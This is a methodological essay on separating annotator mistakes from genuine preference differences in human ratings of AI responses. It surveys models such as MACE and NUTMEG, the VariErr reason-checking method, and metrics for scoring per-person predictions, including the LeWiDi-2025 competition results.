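With two possible answers, a vote from someone who is right nine times in ten multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by nine, while a vote from someone who is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. If someone contradicts the others nine times in ten, their vote for the second response counts as strong evidence for the first. That makes sense if the annotator has mixed up the buttons, but if they simply have the opposite taste, their votes are counted as support for the responses they dislike.

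MACE, a widely used successor from 2013, models carelessness more directly. On any item, an annotator with competence $\theta$ gives the true answer with probability $\theta$ and otherwise "spams", answering from a personal habit such as always clicking the same button.

A small invented case shows what this does to a dissenter. Six people compare the same ten pairs of responses. A, B, C and D make the same choice every time. E always picks the shorter response, which is also the others' choice on five of the ten pairs. F flips a coin and happens to match the others five times too. If E and F each choose "first" and "second" equally often, MACE expects them to match the truth with probability

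$$\theta + \frac{1 - \theta}{2}$$

Both matched half the time, so the best fit is $\theta = 0$ for both.

| Person | How they choose | Matches with A–D | Estimated competence | Answers repeated on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Always the shorter response | 5 of 10 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| F | Coin flip | 5 of 10 | 0 | About 5 of 10 |

E has the clearest preference of anyone but gets the same score as a coin flip. Adding more people like A to D would only make the estimate more certain.

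### Whom the filters remove

Researchers often use such scores to decide whose answers to throw away. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well this works on subjective questions. They needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 annotators rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their experiences of crowdwork. The datasets' creators had identified 15 and 19 percent of participants as spammers, using evidence such as failed attention checks.

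The researchers ranked everyone by three agreement-based scores (MACE competence, average Cohen's kappa with the other annotators, and CrowdTruth) and removed the lowest-ranked people. On the crowdworker survey, none of the scores did better than assuming that nobody was a spammer. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa helped a little, and removing the lowest 2 to 4 percent worked best. Removing more people tended to pull the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators, because many of those removed were honest dissenters.

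The scores fail partly because they penalize disagreement, and most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else. The spammers who stood out were unusually repetitive rather than random. Someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with other people quite often. In the earlier example with five people and four items, A and B chose "first" every time and never disagreed with the majority. If A had been clicking the left-hand button without reading, every agreement score would still have ranked A above E.

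Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5 percent of annotators on the basis of their answers, and suggest also using response times and questions with known answers. Even a study of taste can include questions with known answers, such as a pair in which one response is about a different topic. Using them assumes that people who are careless on these questions are careless elsewhere, which is reasonable for someone who fails several but not for someone who fails one.

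### One true answer per group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption of a single truth. Their model works like MACE, except that each item has a separate true answer for each group of annotators. It assumes that the answers arose as follows:

1. For every item $i$ and group $k$, draw a true answer $T_{ik}$, with all answers equally likely.
2. For every annotator $j$ and item, decide whether the annotator is spamming. This happens with probability $1 - \theta_j$.
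3. If the annotator isn't spamming, they give their own group's true answer.
4. If they are spamming, they answer from their personal habit, $\xi_j$.

The program works backward from the answers to the most plausible true answers, competences and habits. The tester has to supply the groups.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG by simulating 150 annotators, with 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other, and 500 items with two possible answers. The groups held opposite opinions on some items. Each item received five labels, and annotators spammed up to 25 percent of the time on average. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. NUTMEG also recovered most of the smaller group's opinions, which MACE increasingly got wrong as the groups disagreed on more items.

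This test favored the model, because the simulated people behaved exactly as it assumes. Even so, small groups were a problem. With five labels per item and a 20 percent minority, about a third of the items get no label from the minority. In a further simulation, reaching 92 percent accuracy took five labels per item for a group that made up 30 percent of annotators, and would have taken more than 15 for a group of 10 percent. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups agreed on nearly everything, so it can introduce differences that aren't real.

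Using real ratings, Ivey and colleagues grouped people by gender, age, race or education and trained classifiers on the resulting labels. These classifiers predicted the groups' politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on majority labels or on everyone's raw answers. The classifiers did not differ significantly in predicting offensiveness ratings, which the researchers attribute to a lack of systematic differences between the groups.

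NUTMEG can avoid mistaking E's preference for carelessness only if the tester knows about a group that shares it. Suppose E and three others read on their phones and all prefer short responses. If the tester records who uses a phone, NUTMEG can compare E with the other three and will estimate E's competence as high. Without that information, E stays in the same group as A to D and still looks careless.

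Putting E in a group of one doesn't help, because E's answers could all be the group's true answers or all be spam. With two equally common answers, both explanations give every answer a probability of one half, so every value of $\theta$ fits the data equally well. The same is true of F. The model can distinguish a real difference from a mistake only when several members of a group judge the same items, and it then treats any member whose taste differs from the group's as careless.

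When nobody recorded any groups, researchers can infer them from the answers, as *Beyond Majority Voting* does. However, that method fixes the number of groups in advance, usually at three, so it returns three groups even if everyone holds the same view. For example, it sorted 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin into groups of three, three and five. It also scores its predictions against majority labels, which can't show whether the groups see things differently. People who always click on the left would also form a consistent group, even if they shared no view. A tester can guard against some of this by forming the groups from half the items and checking whether members still agree with each other more than with outsiders on the other half. People who always click on the left would pass that check too, so the tester also has to randomize the order of the responses and record it.

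### Asking people for their reasons

Knowing E's reasons would have settled the matter faster than fitting any model. The most developed way to use reasons is the two-round method in VariErr, a dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues in which four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another.

In the first round, annotators labeled 500 items and explained each label they chose. They could choose more than one label per item, so this produced 1,933 explained labels. In the second round, they saw the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, for a total of 7,732 judgments. The researchers count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

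The method caught an especially clear mistake in one item. The first sentence said that a group had made little effort to convert people in Asia to Christianity despite the Jesuit presence there. The second said that the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. All four annotators labeled this a contradiction, but one also marked the second sentence as following from the first, with an explanation about a speaker who doesn't understand something. No such speaker appears in the item, and all four annotators later rejected the explanation, including the one who wrote it.

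Other retractions are harder to interpret. In the item about newspaper preprints, one annotator chose "contradiction" because the first sentence gave a price of 5 or 6 cents, not five dollars, but later withdrew the label. Two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense. The rule counts the label as an error, but the annotator could also have been persuaded to withdraw it.

Removing the errors reduced the disagreement but didn't eliminate it. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, and the average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50. Many items therefore still had more than one label that somebody stood by.

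VariErr keeps a label if at least one of the people who gave it still accepts their own reason for it, even if another has rejected theirs. That rule suits a dataset of acceptable labels, but in personalized testing, a tester who wants to know what one person thinks should apply it to each person separately.

The method assumes that people can report their real reason for an answer, and that if they later reject that reason, the first answer was wrong. This works best for reasons that can be false, such as "I chose this one because it mentions side effects" when the chosen reply doesn't mention them. A reason like "I prefer shorter replies" can't be false in the same way, so accepting it again a month later is closer to an ordinary retest. Asking people to judge their own reasons before they see anyone else's is safer.

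It also takes time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly five minutes per item in total. A tester could save much of this time by asking for reasons only on contested items and a few others for comparison.

### Can software find the errors?

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether any method could find the errors without the second round's self-checks. Each method ranked the 878 item-label combinations from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when real errors are nearer the top. A random order scores 14.7 because about 15 percent of the labels were errors.

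| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| Datamaps: how unlikely a small model finds the label while training on the data | 22.8 |
| GPT-4, reading the annotators' explanations | 31.3 |
| Counting how many of the four annotators gave the label | 40.8 |
| Counting other annotators' approvals of the explanations | 46.5 |
| Label counts, with ties broken by Datamaps | 50.4 |

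Simple counting did well partly because of how the researchers defined an error. They counted a label as an error only if everyone who chose it took it back, so one retraction was enough for a label that one person chose, but a label that four people chose needed four. Rarity is also a poor sign of error when a tester is looking for individual differences, because unusual tastes produce rare answers too.

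Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors. Nearly all the rest were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer, and a study of disagreement needs to keep those labels. The methods also had no information about who gave each label, although *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the four annotators used the three labels in different proportions and aren't interchangeable.

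Later work has reduced the human effort required but hasn't improved accuracy. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write explanations for every possible label and then score them, so no person had to explain anything. Its best result for finding VariErr's errors was 26.8, below GPT-4's 31.3. The scores aren't quite comparable, because GPT-4 was given the annotators' own reasons, while the models in *EVADE* were given model-written ones. The models also produced reasons for practically every label, including many that no annotator had chosen, so a good argument for a label doesn't show that a particular person believed it.

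Zuo and colleagues found a benefit for training. Small classifiers matched crowdworkers' answers better after removing the labels that language models had flagged than after removing the labels that annotators had retracted. One classifier's best weighted F1 was 0.68 with the flagged labels removed, compared with 0.61 with the retracted labels removed and 0.62 with nothing removed. But compared with removing nothing, removing the flagged labels mostly didn't improve the match with the full spread of the crowd's answers. The crowd's answers also contain mistakes, so matching them better doesn't prove that the language models found more mistakes.

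Both studies used language models much weaker than those of late 2026, and newer ones would probably catch more misreadings. But better reasoning still wouldn't let a model predict whether a particular annotator would stand by an answer that makes sense if asked again.

### Separating what people notice from what they value

Two people may choose different responses because they notice different things, or because they notice the same things and care about them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by asking which response is better overall and also which is more specific, which is more insightful, and so on. It uses "perception" for the answers about individual qualities and "prioritization" for how much each quality matters to the overall choice.

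They mainly studied LLM judges. Twenty-one of them compared 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 qualities, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then fitted a set of weights for each judge $j$:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_j + \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_j$ records which response the judge thought had more of each quality, $\mathbf{w}_j$ holds the weights, and $b_j$ is any general lean toward response A.

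For one pair of responses about home workouts, all 19 judges in the main analysis found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found A more insightful, yet the 19 split 8–11 on the winner. Different weights on these qualities could cause such a split. If a quality scores +1 when A has more of it and −1 when B does, a judge with a weight of 1 on specificity and 2 on insight gets −1 + 2 = 1, which means a 73 percent chance of choosing A. Swapping the weights gives −1 and a 27 percent chance.

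When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the qualities, compared with 91.9 percent when they chose the same winner. These figures leave out two judges whose answers depended heavily on the order of the responses, and any comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order changed. These exclusions probably raise agreement. With all 21 judges, agreement between those that chose different winners was 83.6 percent.

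The weights look like real properties of the judges. When the researchers fitted them on separate halves of the data, each judge's two sets of weights matched closely, with a reliability of at least 0.91. Different judges' weights had an average correlation of only 0.61.

Average agreement is high, but there are important exceptions. Judges that chose different winners agreed only 64.2 percent of the time on which response was more factually accurate, and 66.0 percent on whose final answer was more correct. These are the qualities a judge can be wrong about, so a tester can check the judgments against evidence and correct any mistakes before asking about priorities.

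### What 21 cases can show about people

The evidence about people is much more limited. Seven raters judged 23 cases, and the researchers had picked 21 of these because the LLM judges disagreed about them. On those 21, two raters chose the same winner 57.6 percent of the time and agreed on qualities 92.8 percent of the time.

This shows that people can agree about what two responses are like and still disagree about which is better. The cases were chosen for disagreement, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. The raters also compared only 55 qualities across the 23 cases, two or three per case, and a different selection might have produced less agreement.

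The result doesn't show that the raters had different priorities either. Raters with no real preference would pick winners at random and agree 50 percent of the time, which isn't far below the observed 57.6 percent, but they could still all see which response was longer. The researchers could rule out random picking for the LLM judges because each judge's weights in one half of the data recurred in the other. Cao and colleagues report no such test for the raters, and 21 cases would be far too few for one.

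To apply the method to one person, a tester would need many more judgments and far fewer qualities. Forty pairs are too few to estimate 87 weights, but they may reveal a strong preference for brevity. The tester can then fit the brevity weight on half the pairs and check whether it predicts the person's judgments on the other half.

But a person's choices can give a stable weight to a feature the person doesn't value. Someone who wants accurate responses may keep choosing long ones because length looks like thoroughness. Their choices would show a consistent preference for length, which they might reject if asked. The linear formula also misses priorities that change with the request, such as wanting short answers to factual questions but detailed letters.

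### Why stated criteria aren't enough

Asking people what they value would be simpler than using the weights. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota et al., 2026) tried something close to this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts described their backgrounds, wrote down their scoring criteria and explained some of their scores. The researchers used this information to adjust a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and checked how often its scores exactly matched each expert's.

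Adding an expert's criteria to their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts, better for one and no different for the other. Adding the explained examples didn't fix this. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, so the criteria may be rationalizations.

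The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Most of the drops were under five percentage points and, judging by the percentages, often amounted to one to three predictions per expert. Only one expert's drop, from about 32 to 18 percent, was large. The model was small and the researchers tried only one way of inserting the criteria, so the model may have used good criteria badly. The experts' scores were also unstable. Only 37.5 percent were unchanged after about three months, although that figure may rest on very few scores.

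A tester should use an expert's stated criteria as predictions of their choices rather than as a full account of their scores, and shouldn't dismiss a score because it breaks the expert's own rules. If an expert says they value brevity, their choices on new pairs should show it. If the choices don't, the tester can show the expert a few that conflict with the rule and ask whether they would change the choices or the rule.

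### When the question is at fault

With all these methods, a problem caused by a badly designed question can look like a person's mistake. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) offer a way to check the question first, by breaking each category into yes-or-no criteria and looking at which criteria people disagree on.

Five language models applied nine criteria to 4,699 sentences from commercial documents to sort them by the kind of benefit they offer a buyer. When at least one model labeled a sentence as stating a mandatory requirement, the models split 3–2, either for or against that label, 38 percent of the time. For perceived quality, the figure was 23 percent. The instructions didn't specify whether "mandatory" meant required by law, by contract or by the way a business operates.

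Another fault was that the categories overlapped. Annotators had to choose one category per sentence, but 44.6 percent of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one. For example, software that automates routine work can save money, make staff happier and reduce compliance errors, so people who agree that it does all three may still give different labels. Five human experts disagreed most about the same two categories that overlapped most for the models.

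A vague criterion needs clearer wording, while overlapping categories need either multiple labels or a rule for choosing one. Rair and colleagues acknowledge that a split vote on a criterion can also reflect legitimate differences between annotators. One way to find out is to clarify the wording and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, it came from how the question was worded.

### Choosing a check

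The right check depends on what the data contain. Evaluators should treat any dissenting answer as undetermined until they have positive evidence that it is a mistake or a real difference.

| Data available | Evidence of a mistake | Evidence of a real difference |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that facts can settle | The facts contradict it | None, because everyone should get the same answer |
| Known-answer questions and response times | The person fails several clear questions, or answers too fast to have read the item | None, because attentive people also make mistakes |
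| Recorded groups, with several members judging each item | Weak: the person departs from their own group at random | The group's departure from others recurs on new items |
| Reasons, judged again later | The person rejects a reason that rested on a misreading | The person stands by a reason that fits the item |
| Judgments of separate qualities, for many items per person | The person is wrong about a quality that facts can settle | Weights from half the items predict the other half |
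| One answer per person and item, and nothing else | None | None |

A tester can go through the checks in this order:

1. Look for faults in the question, and set aside items where they explain the split.
2. Settle factual matters with evidence.
3. Remove people who fail the attention checks, but nobody on the basis of disagreement alone.
4. For the dissenting answers that remain, use whichever of the other checks the data allow. If two checks conflict, the answer stays undetermined.
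5. If the people are still reachable, ask for reasons or repeats on a random sample of the undetermined answers, to estimate how many are mistakes.

In the example with five people and four items, we can't tell whether E's three dissenting votes are mistakes or real differences, because the data contain no reasons, repeated votes, groups or quality judgments. If E says they chose the second response on item 2 because only that one had a recipe, but neither response has one, that vote was a mistake. If E says they chose the second response on all three items because it was shorter, and it was, the votes probably reflect a real preference. The evidence for that preference would be much stronger if E also chose the shorter response on a dozen new pairs.

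Undetermined answers should stay in the dataset under their own label. Deleting them would leave mostly answers that agree with the majority, which would make the people in the dataset look more alike than they are. Counting them all as real differences would make people look less alike than they are.

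## Scoring predictions for individual people

Once testers know which answers they can trust, they can hold some back, have a system predict them and count how often it is right. Using a different score can change the result. In the five-person example, one set of predictions gets a perfect score on a common measure but gets half of the individual answers wrong.

### One answer at a time

For a choice between two responses, a prediction is either right or wrong. The individual error rate is the share of predictions that are wrong:

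$$\text{error rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\left[\hat{y}_{ij} \neq y_{ij}\right]$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to item $j$, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the prediction, and $n$ is the number of answers scored. The bracket equals 1 when the prediction differs from the answer and 0 otherwise. In the five-person example, the consensus baseline's error rate is 25 percent.

On a rating scale, some misses are worse than others. The normalized absolute distance divides each miss by $w$, the difference between the highest and lowest possible rating:

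$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|\hat{y}_{ij} - y_{ij}|}{w}$$

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) includes an item in which Steve says "hi!" and the other person replies "hi". On a scale from 1 to 6, four people rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2. Predicting 1 for everyone misses by 0.75 points on average, which is a distance of 0.15 after dividing by the scale's range, $w = 5$. Predicting 2 for everyone also gives 0.15, although it gets one rating exactly right instead of two. With only two possible answers, $w$ is 1 and the distance equals the error rate.

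Testers also have to decide whether to average over answers, people or items. Suppose a system wrongly predicts 10 percent of one person's 100 answers, and 40 percent of the answers from ten other people who gave 10 each. The error rate is 25 percent averaged over answers but 37 percent averaged over people. The second figure better describes how well the system serves its users. The LeWiDi-2025 competition averaged within each item first, so in its irony data, where 2 to 21 people judged each item, one person's answer could count about ten times as much as another's.

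### The spread of answers

Some systems predict how a group will divide instead of what each member will say. The Manhattan distance used for the Arabic comments extends to any number of possible answers:

$$MD = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$ and $q_k$ is the predicted share. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. The consensus baseline predicts that 100 percent of people will say "first", so its distance is 0 on item 1, 0.4 on item 2, and 0.8 on items 3 and 4, with a mean of 0.5.

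Manhattan distance ignores the order of the answers. If a system predicted that everyone would rate Steve's exchange 4, or that everyone would rate it 6, the distance would be 2 either way. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones:

$$W = \sum_{k} |P_k - Q_k|$$

Here $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the actual and predicted shares of people who answered $k$ or lower. The distance is 2.25 for the prediction of 4 and 4.25 for the prediction of 6. With two possible answers, the distance is half the Manhattan distance, so the consensus baseline scores 0.25. Its maximum depends on the length of the scale, so testers should divide it by the range before comparing it across datasets.

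A Manhattan distance is hard to picture, so Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, propose soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of $p_k$ and $q_k$ for each answer. It equals $1 - MD/2$, so the consensus baseline, with a distance of 0.5, has a soft accuracy of 75 percent, meaning that it correctly predicts three quarters of the distribution. They prefer soft accuracy to a popular score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is easier to read. They prove that the Jensen–Shannon score is never lower than soft accuracy, and it can be close to its maximum even when a prediction is wrong. For example, a system that predicts a 40–60 split when people split 60–40 has the majority backward, but its Jensen–Shannon score is 0.97, compared with a soft accuracy of 0.80.

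Earlier LeWiDi competitions used cross-entropy:

$$CE = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

The organizers dropped cross-entropy for LeWiDi-2025, citing a 2024 analysis by Rizzi and colleagues that found it had several counterintuitive properties. The five-person example illustrates a possible objection. Lower scores are better, but a perfect prediction of the 3–2 split on item 3 scores 0.67, while a wrong prediction of 60 percent "first" on item 1, where everyone said "first", scores 0.51.

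Cross-entropy is also infinite when a system assigns zero probability to an answer that someone chose. Software avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number. On item 2, the consensus baseline scores 2.8 if that number is one in a million and 5.5 if it is one in a trillion. Bazaid and Zubiaga did not use cross-entropy as a main score because their language models often predicted that nobody would dissent.

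### Right totals, wrong people

Suppose a predictor gets every vote count right but names the wrong people as dissenters. It predicts that A dissents on item 2, and that A and B dissent on items 3 and 4. The real dissenters were E on item 2, C and E on item 3, and D and E on item 4.

| Predictions | Individual error rate | Mean Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| "First" for everyone | 25% | 0.5 |
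| Right vote counts, wrong dissenters | 50% | 0 |
| A 75–25 split on every item | 25% | 0.3 |
| E's answers right, "first" for everyone else | 10% | 0.2 |

The second predictor describes the group perfectly and is no better than a coin flip for its members. The third is also instructive. It beats the consensus baseline on distance by hedging, although it predicts the same thing about every item and so can't identify the contested ones. (Its error rate assumes that it names the likelier answer when it has to choose.)

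Real models show the same conflict. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which about ten crowdworkers per item chose a connecting word, such as "because", to put between two sentences. The paper compared a model trained on the distribution of answers with one that learned a representation of each of the 164 workers. With the connecting words sorted into 17 categories, the distribution model was closer to the actual vote shares, with a Manhattan distance of 0.88 against 1.19 for the worker-specific model. But it predicted only 29 percent of individual answers correctly, compared with 44 percent for the worker-specific model.

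With five broad categories, the worker-specific model did better on both measures. It predicted 84 percent of individual answers correctly. When the researchers used its most common prediction for each item as the prediction for every worker, accuracy fell to 50 percent. This comparison is a good way to measure what personalization adds, because the same model makes both sets of predictions.

Testers can check whether a distribution model is merely hedging by seeing if it predicts closer votes on contested items than on unanimous ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga calculated how often models would do this for a random pair of comments, one contested and one unanimous. Their best Arabic encoder reached 67 percent and a simple model based on word counts reached about 60, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

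### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

LeWiDi-2025 is the largest recent comparison of systems on both kinds of prediction. Systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item in Task A and each annotator's own answer in Task B. Fifteen teams took part, though not all entered every dataset or both tasks.

The organizers chose four datasets. In one, 872 people rated the sarcasm of replies in everyday situations. In another, 506 people said whether Twitter and Reddit replies in nine languages were ironic. The other two had only four annotators each, who also explained their answers. In one of these, the annotators rated how close in meaning two Quora questions were, on a scale from −5 to 5. The other used the first-round labels from VariErr.

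| Dataset | Past answers per person | Individual answers: best system | Individual answers: baseline | Distribution: best system | Distribution: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 120 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| Sarcasm | 29 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase | 400 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| VariErr | 361 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

Lower scores are better on every measure. Scores are comparable only within the same dataset and task, because Irony and VariErr use error rates and Manhattan distances, while the two rating-scale datasets use normalized absolute distances and Wasserstein distances. The baseline predicts the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data for every item.

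For irony, a baseline that gives every reply the same label gets 31.6 percent of individual answers wrong, while the best entry got 28.9 percent wrong. Four of the eight entries did worse than the baseline, and only the best entry did significantly better.

Results were far better on the paraphrase and VariErr data, where systems had hundreds of past answers from each annotator. The leading systems also used the annotators' explanations. But these test sets contained only 50 items each, compared with 3,756 for irony, and predicting the answers of four people with long records is much easier than serving thousands of users who have each given a little feedback. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that irony was hard because so many people took part, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the sarcasm data had more annotators and fewer answers from each.

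The competition's baseline is also weaker than the consensus baseline. It uses the most common answer in the whole dataset and no information about the item, so a system can beat it using the item's text alone. The consensus baseline uses other people's actual votes on the same item. Those votes don't exist when a chatbot has just written a new response, so a deployed system can't use them. A fair test therefore needs to compare the system with both the consensus baseline and a version of itself that has no information about the individual.

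### Past judgments and demographics

The overall winner of both tasks was Opt-ICL, which Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. It uses Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, in the version with 12 billion parameters. Sorensen and Choi first trained it on more than 40 datasets in which answers vary, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a person's answer, the system works as follows:

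1. Put the person's demographic details in the prompt, followed by as many of their past judgments as fit. That was about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other datasets.
2. Add the new item and calculate the probability of each possible answer.
3. For yes-or-no questions, predict the more probable answer. For ratings, predict the median, because it minimizes the expected absolute distance.
4. For Task A, average the probabilities over all the annotators of the item. On two datasets, mixing in the single-answer predictions from step 3 had scored better on practice data, so they did that as well.

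The runner-up used a similar method. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes prompting language models with examples of each annotator's past answers, then combining the individual predictions into a distribution.

Sorensen and Choi also tested what happened to individual predictions when they removed information from the prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | VariErr |
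|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and past judgments | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Past judgments only | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Demographics and one past judgment | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |

People's past judgments predict their next answer better than their age or gender does. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on irony, where it raised the error rate by 0.6 percentage points. Removing all but one past judgment raised it by 1.6 points on irony and made a much larger difference on the paraphrase data.

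The table also helps separate understanding the text from knowing the person. On sarcasm, the baseline scored 0.239, and the system improved on this to 0.185 with one past judgment and 0.156 with all of them. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore needed almost no personal history. This division is approximate because the system was trained for prompts with many examples and may handle short ones badly.

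Demographics may still be useful despite these results. Sorensen and Choi removed them only when past judgments were still available. They never tested demographics without past judgments, and a new user usually has none. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity in particular improved a smaller model, though its irony score wasn't significantly better than the baseline.

When demographic details improve predictions, they may do so by identifying individual annotators. In a group of four annotators, nationality and age are enough to identify one person. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that models trained with demographic details rely more on signals about particular annotators than on patterns that hold for a group.

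LeWiDi-2025 couldn't settle whether demographics help predict new users' answers because, as its organizers acknowledge, the systems had seen every test annotator during training. To test how well a system predicts new users' answers, testers should keep some people out of training entirely, then measure its accuracy on them when it is given 0, 5 and 20 of each person's answers. Demographics are most likely to help when the system has no answers from the person.

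### What to report besides the average

A system with 75 percent average accuracy might be right three quarters of the time for everyone, or nearly always right for most people and useless for the rest. Testers should therefore publish the accuracy for each person, or at least the range.

The lowest individual score can mislead, because someone will come last by chance even if the system is equally accurate for everyone. If a system is 75 percent accurate for each of 40 people and the tester scores 40 answers per person, the lowest score will typically be about 60 percent. A better method is to use half of the test items to identify the people with the lowest scores, then report the system's accuracy for those people on the other half.

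Accuracy on items where a person departs from the majority has a similar problem, because reporting errors can also look like departures. If someone agrees with the majority on 80 of 100 items and reports their preference correctly 90 percent of the time, their recorded answers will include 18 real departures and 8 errors that look like departures. A perfect predictor of this person's preferences would match only 18 of those 26 answers, or 69 percent, despite matching 90 percent of all their answers. If the person departed on only 10 items, it would match half of the recorded departures.

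The tester can solve this by asking each person the same questions twice, selecting the items on which the person's first answer differed from the majority's, and scoring the predictions against the second answer. The perfect predictor is then right 90 percent of the time again, because the slips that affected the selection don't affect the new answers.

Without retests, testers can instead look at the departures that the system predicts. For a choice between two responses, the gain in accuracy over the consensus baseline is

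$$\text{gain} = d\,(2r - 1)$$

where $d$ is the share of answers for which the system predicts a departure from the majority, and $r$ is the share of those predictions that are right. Each correct one gains an answer that the baseline gets wrong, and each incorrect one loses an answer that the baseline gets right. Personalization therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the predicted departures are right. A system that always contradicts the majority finds every real departure, but its low $r$ gives it away.

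The size of a gain means little without the ceiling on accuracy that retests provide. Testers can report the share of the possible gain that a system achieved:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

On irony, the LeWiDi winner's accuracy was 71.1 percent, compared with 68.4 percent for the baseline. If people repeated their irony judgments as consistently as Abercrombie and colleagues' crowdworkers repeated judgments of offensiveness, the highest achievable accuracy would be between 74.4 and 84.9 percent, and the winner's 2.7-point gain would be between 16 and 45 percent of the possible gain. People may be more or less consistent about irony than about offensiveness, but the small improvement could be a larger share of what was achievable than it looks.

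Finally, testers can check whether the predictions preserve who agrees with whom. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Multi-Annotator Tendency Learning*, put the Cohen's kappa of every pair of annotators into a matrix $M$, do the same with the predicted answers to get $M'$, and calculate

$$DIC = \frac{\lVert M - M' \rVert}{\lVert M \rVert}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A DIC of 0 means the pattern of agreement is the same, and random answers score around 0.9 on the paper's data. A model with a better DIC can be less accurate. When ten people judged how safe streets looked in photographs, one model was right 52 percent of the time and had a DIC of 0.32, while another was right 46 percent of the time and had a slightly better DIC of 0.29.

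Kappa is undefined for A and B in the five-person example, but percent agreement can be used instead. The DIC is then 0.57 for the consensus baseline, 0.48 for the predictor that identifies the wrong people as dissenters, and 0.31 for the one that predicts E's answer correctly and predicts "first" for everyone else.

DIC can't replace accuracy, because reversing every answer leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged, so predictions that were always wrong could have a perfect DIC. DIC also penalizes a system for ignoring noise. Two people with identical tastes who each report them correctly 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of items, but a system that predicts their tastes perfectly will have them agree on every item. DIC is most useful for comparing systems with similar accuracy, especially if the goal is to simulate a panel of people.

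### People who disagree with others

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 English datasets. It gave each annotator a disagreement score, which is the share of other annotators who answered differently on a text, averaged over all the texts the annotator judged. In the five-person example, A and B score 0.31, C and D score 0.38, and E scores 0.63.

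Annotators with higher disagreement scores had larger prediction errors than others in the same dataset. Error here is the squared difference between the predicted and actual values, divided by the squared range of the scale. Each standard deviation of disagreement added 0.025 to the error (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). If the usual error were 0.10, an increase of one standard deviation would move predictions from about 32 points off to about 35 on a 100-point scale. The effect is modest, but it persisted when the researchers left out any one family of methods or resampled the datasets.

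Yung and colleagues found a larger gap with their 17 categories. Their worker-specific model was right 25 percent of the time for workers with low agreement, 46 percent for the middle group and 44 percent for the high group. With five categories, the model's accuracy differed by at most four percentage points across the three groups.

Lowmanstone and colleagues interpret their result as a bias toward people with popular opinions. That may be right, but careless answers could also explain it, because people who answer carelessly also disagree with others, and random answers can't be predicted reliably. In the earlier example with ten pairs of responses, E always chose the shorter response and F chose at random. Both disagreed with the others equally often, but a system could learn to predict E perfectly. To show that a system is biased against unusual opinions, testers would need to compare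 its accuracy for each person with the highest accuracy possible for that person.

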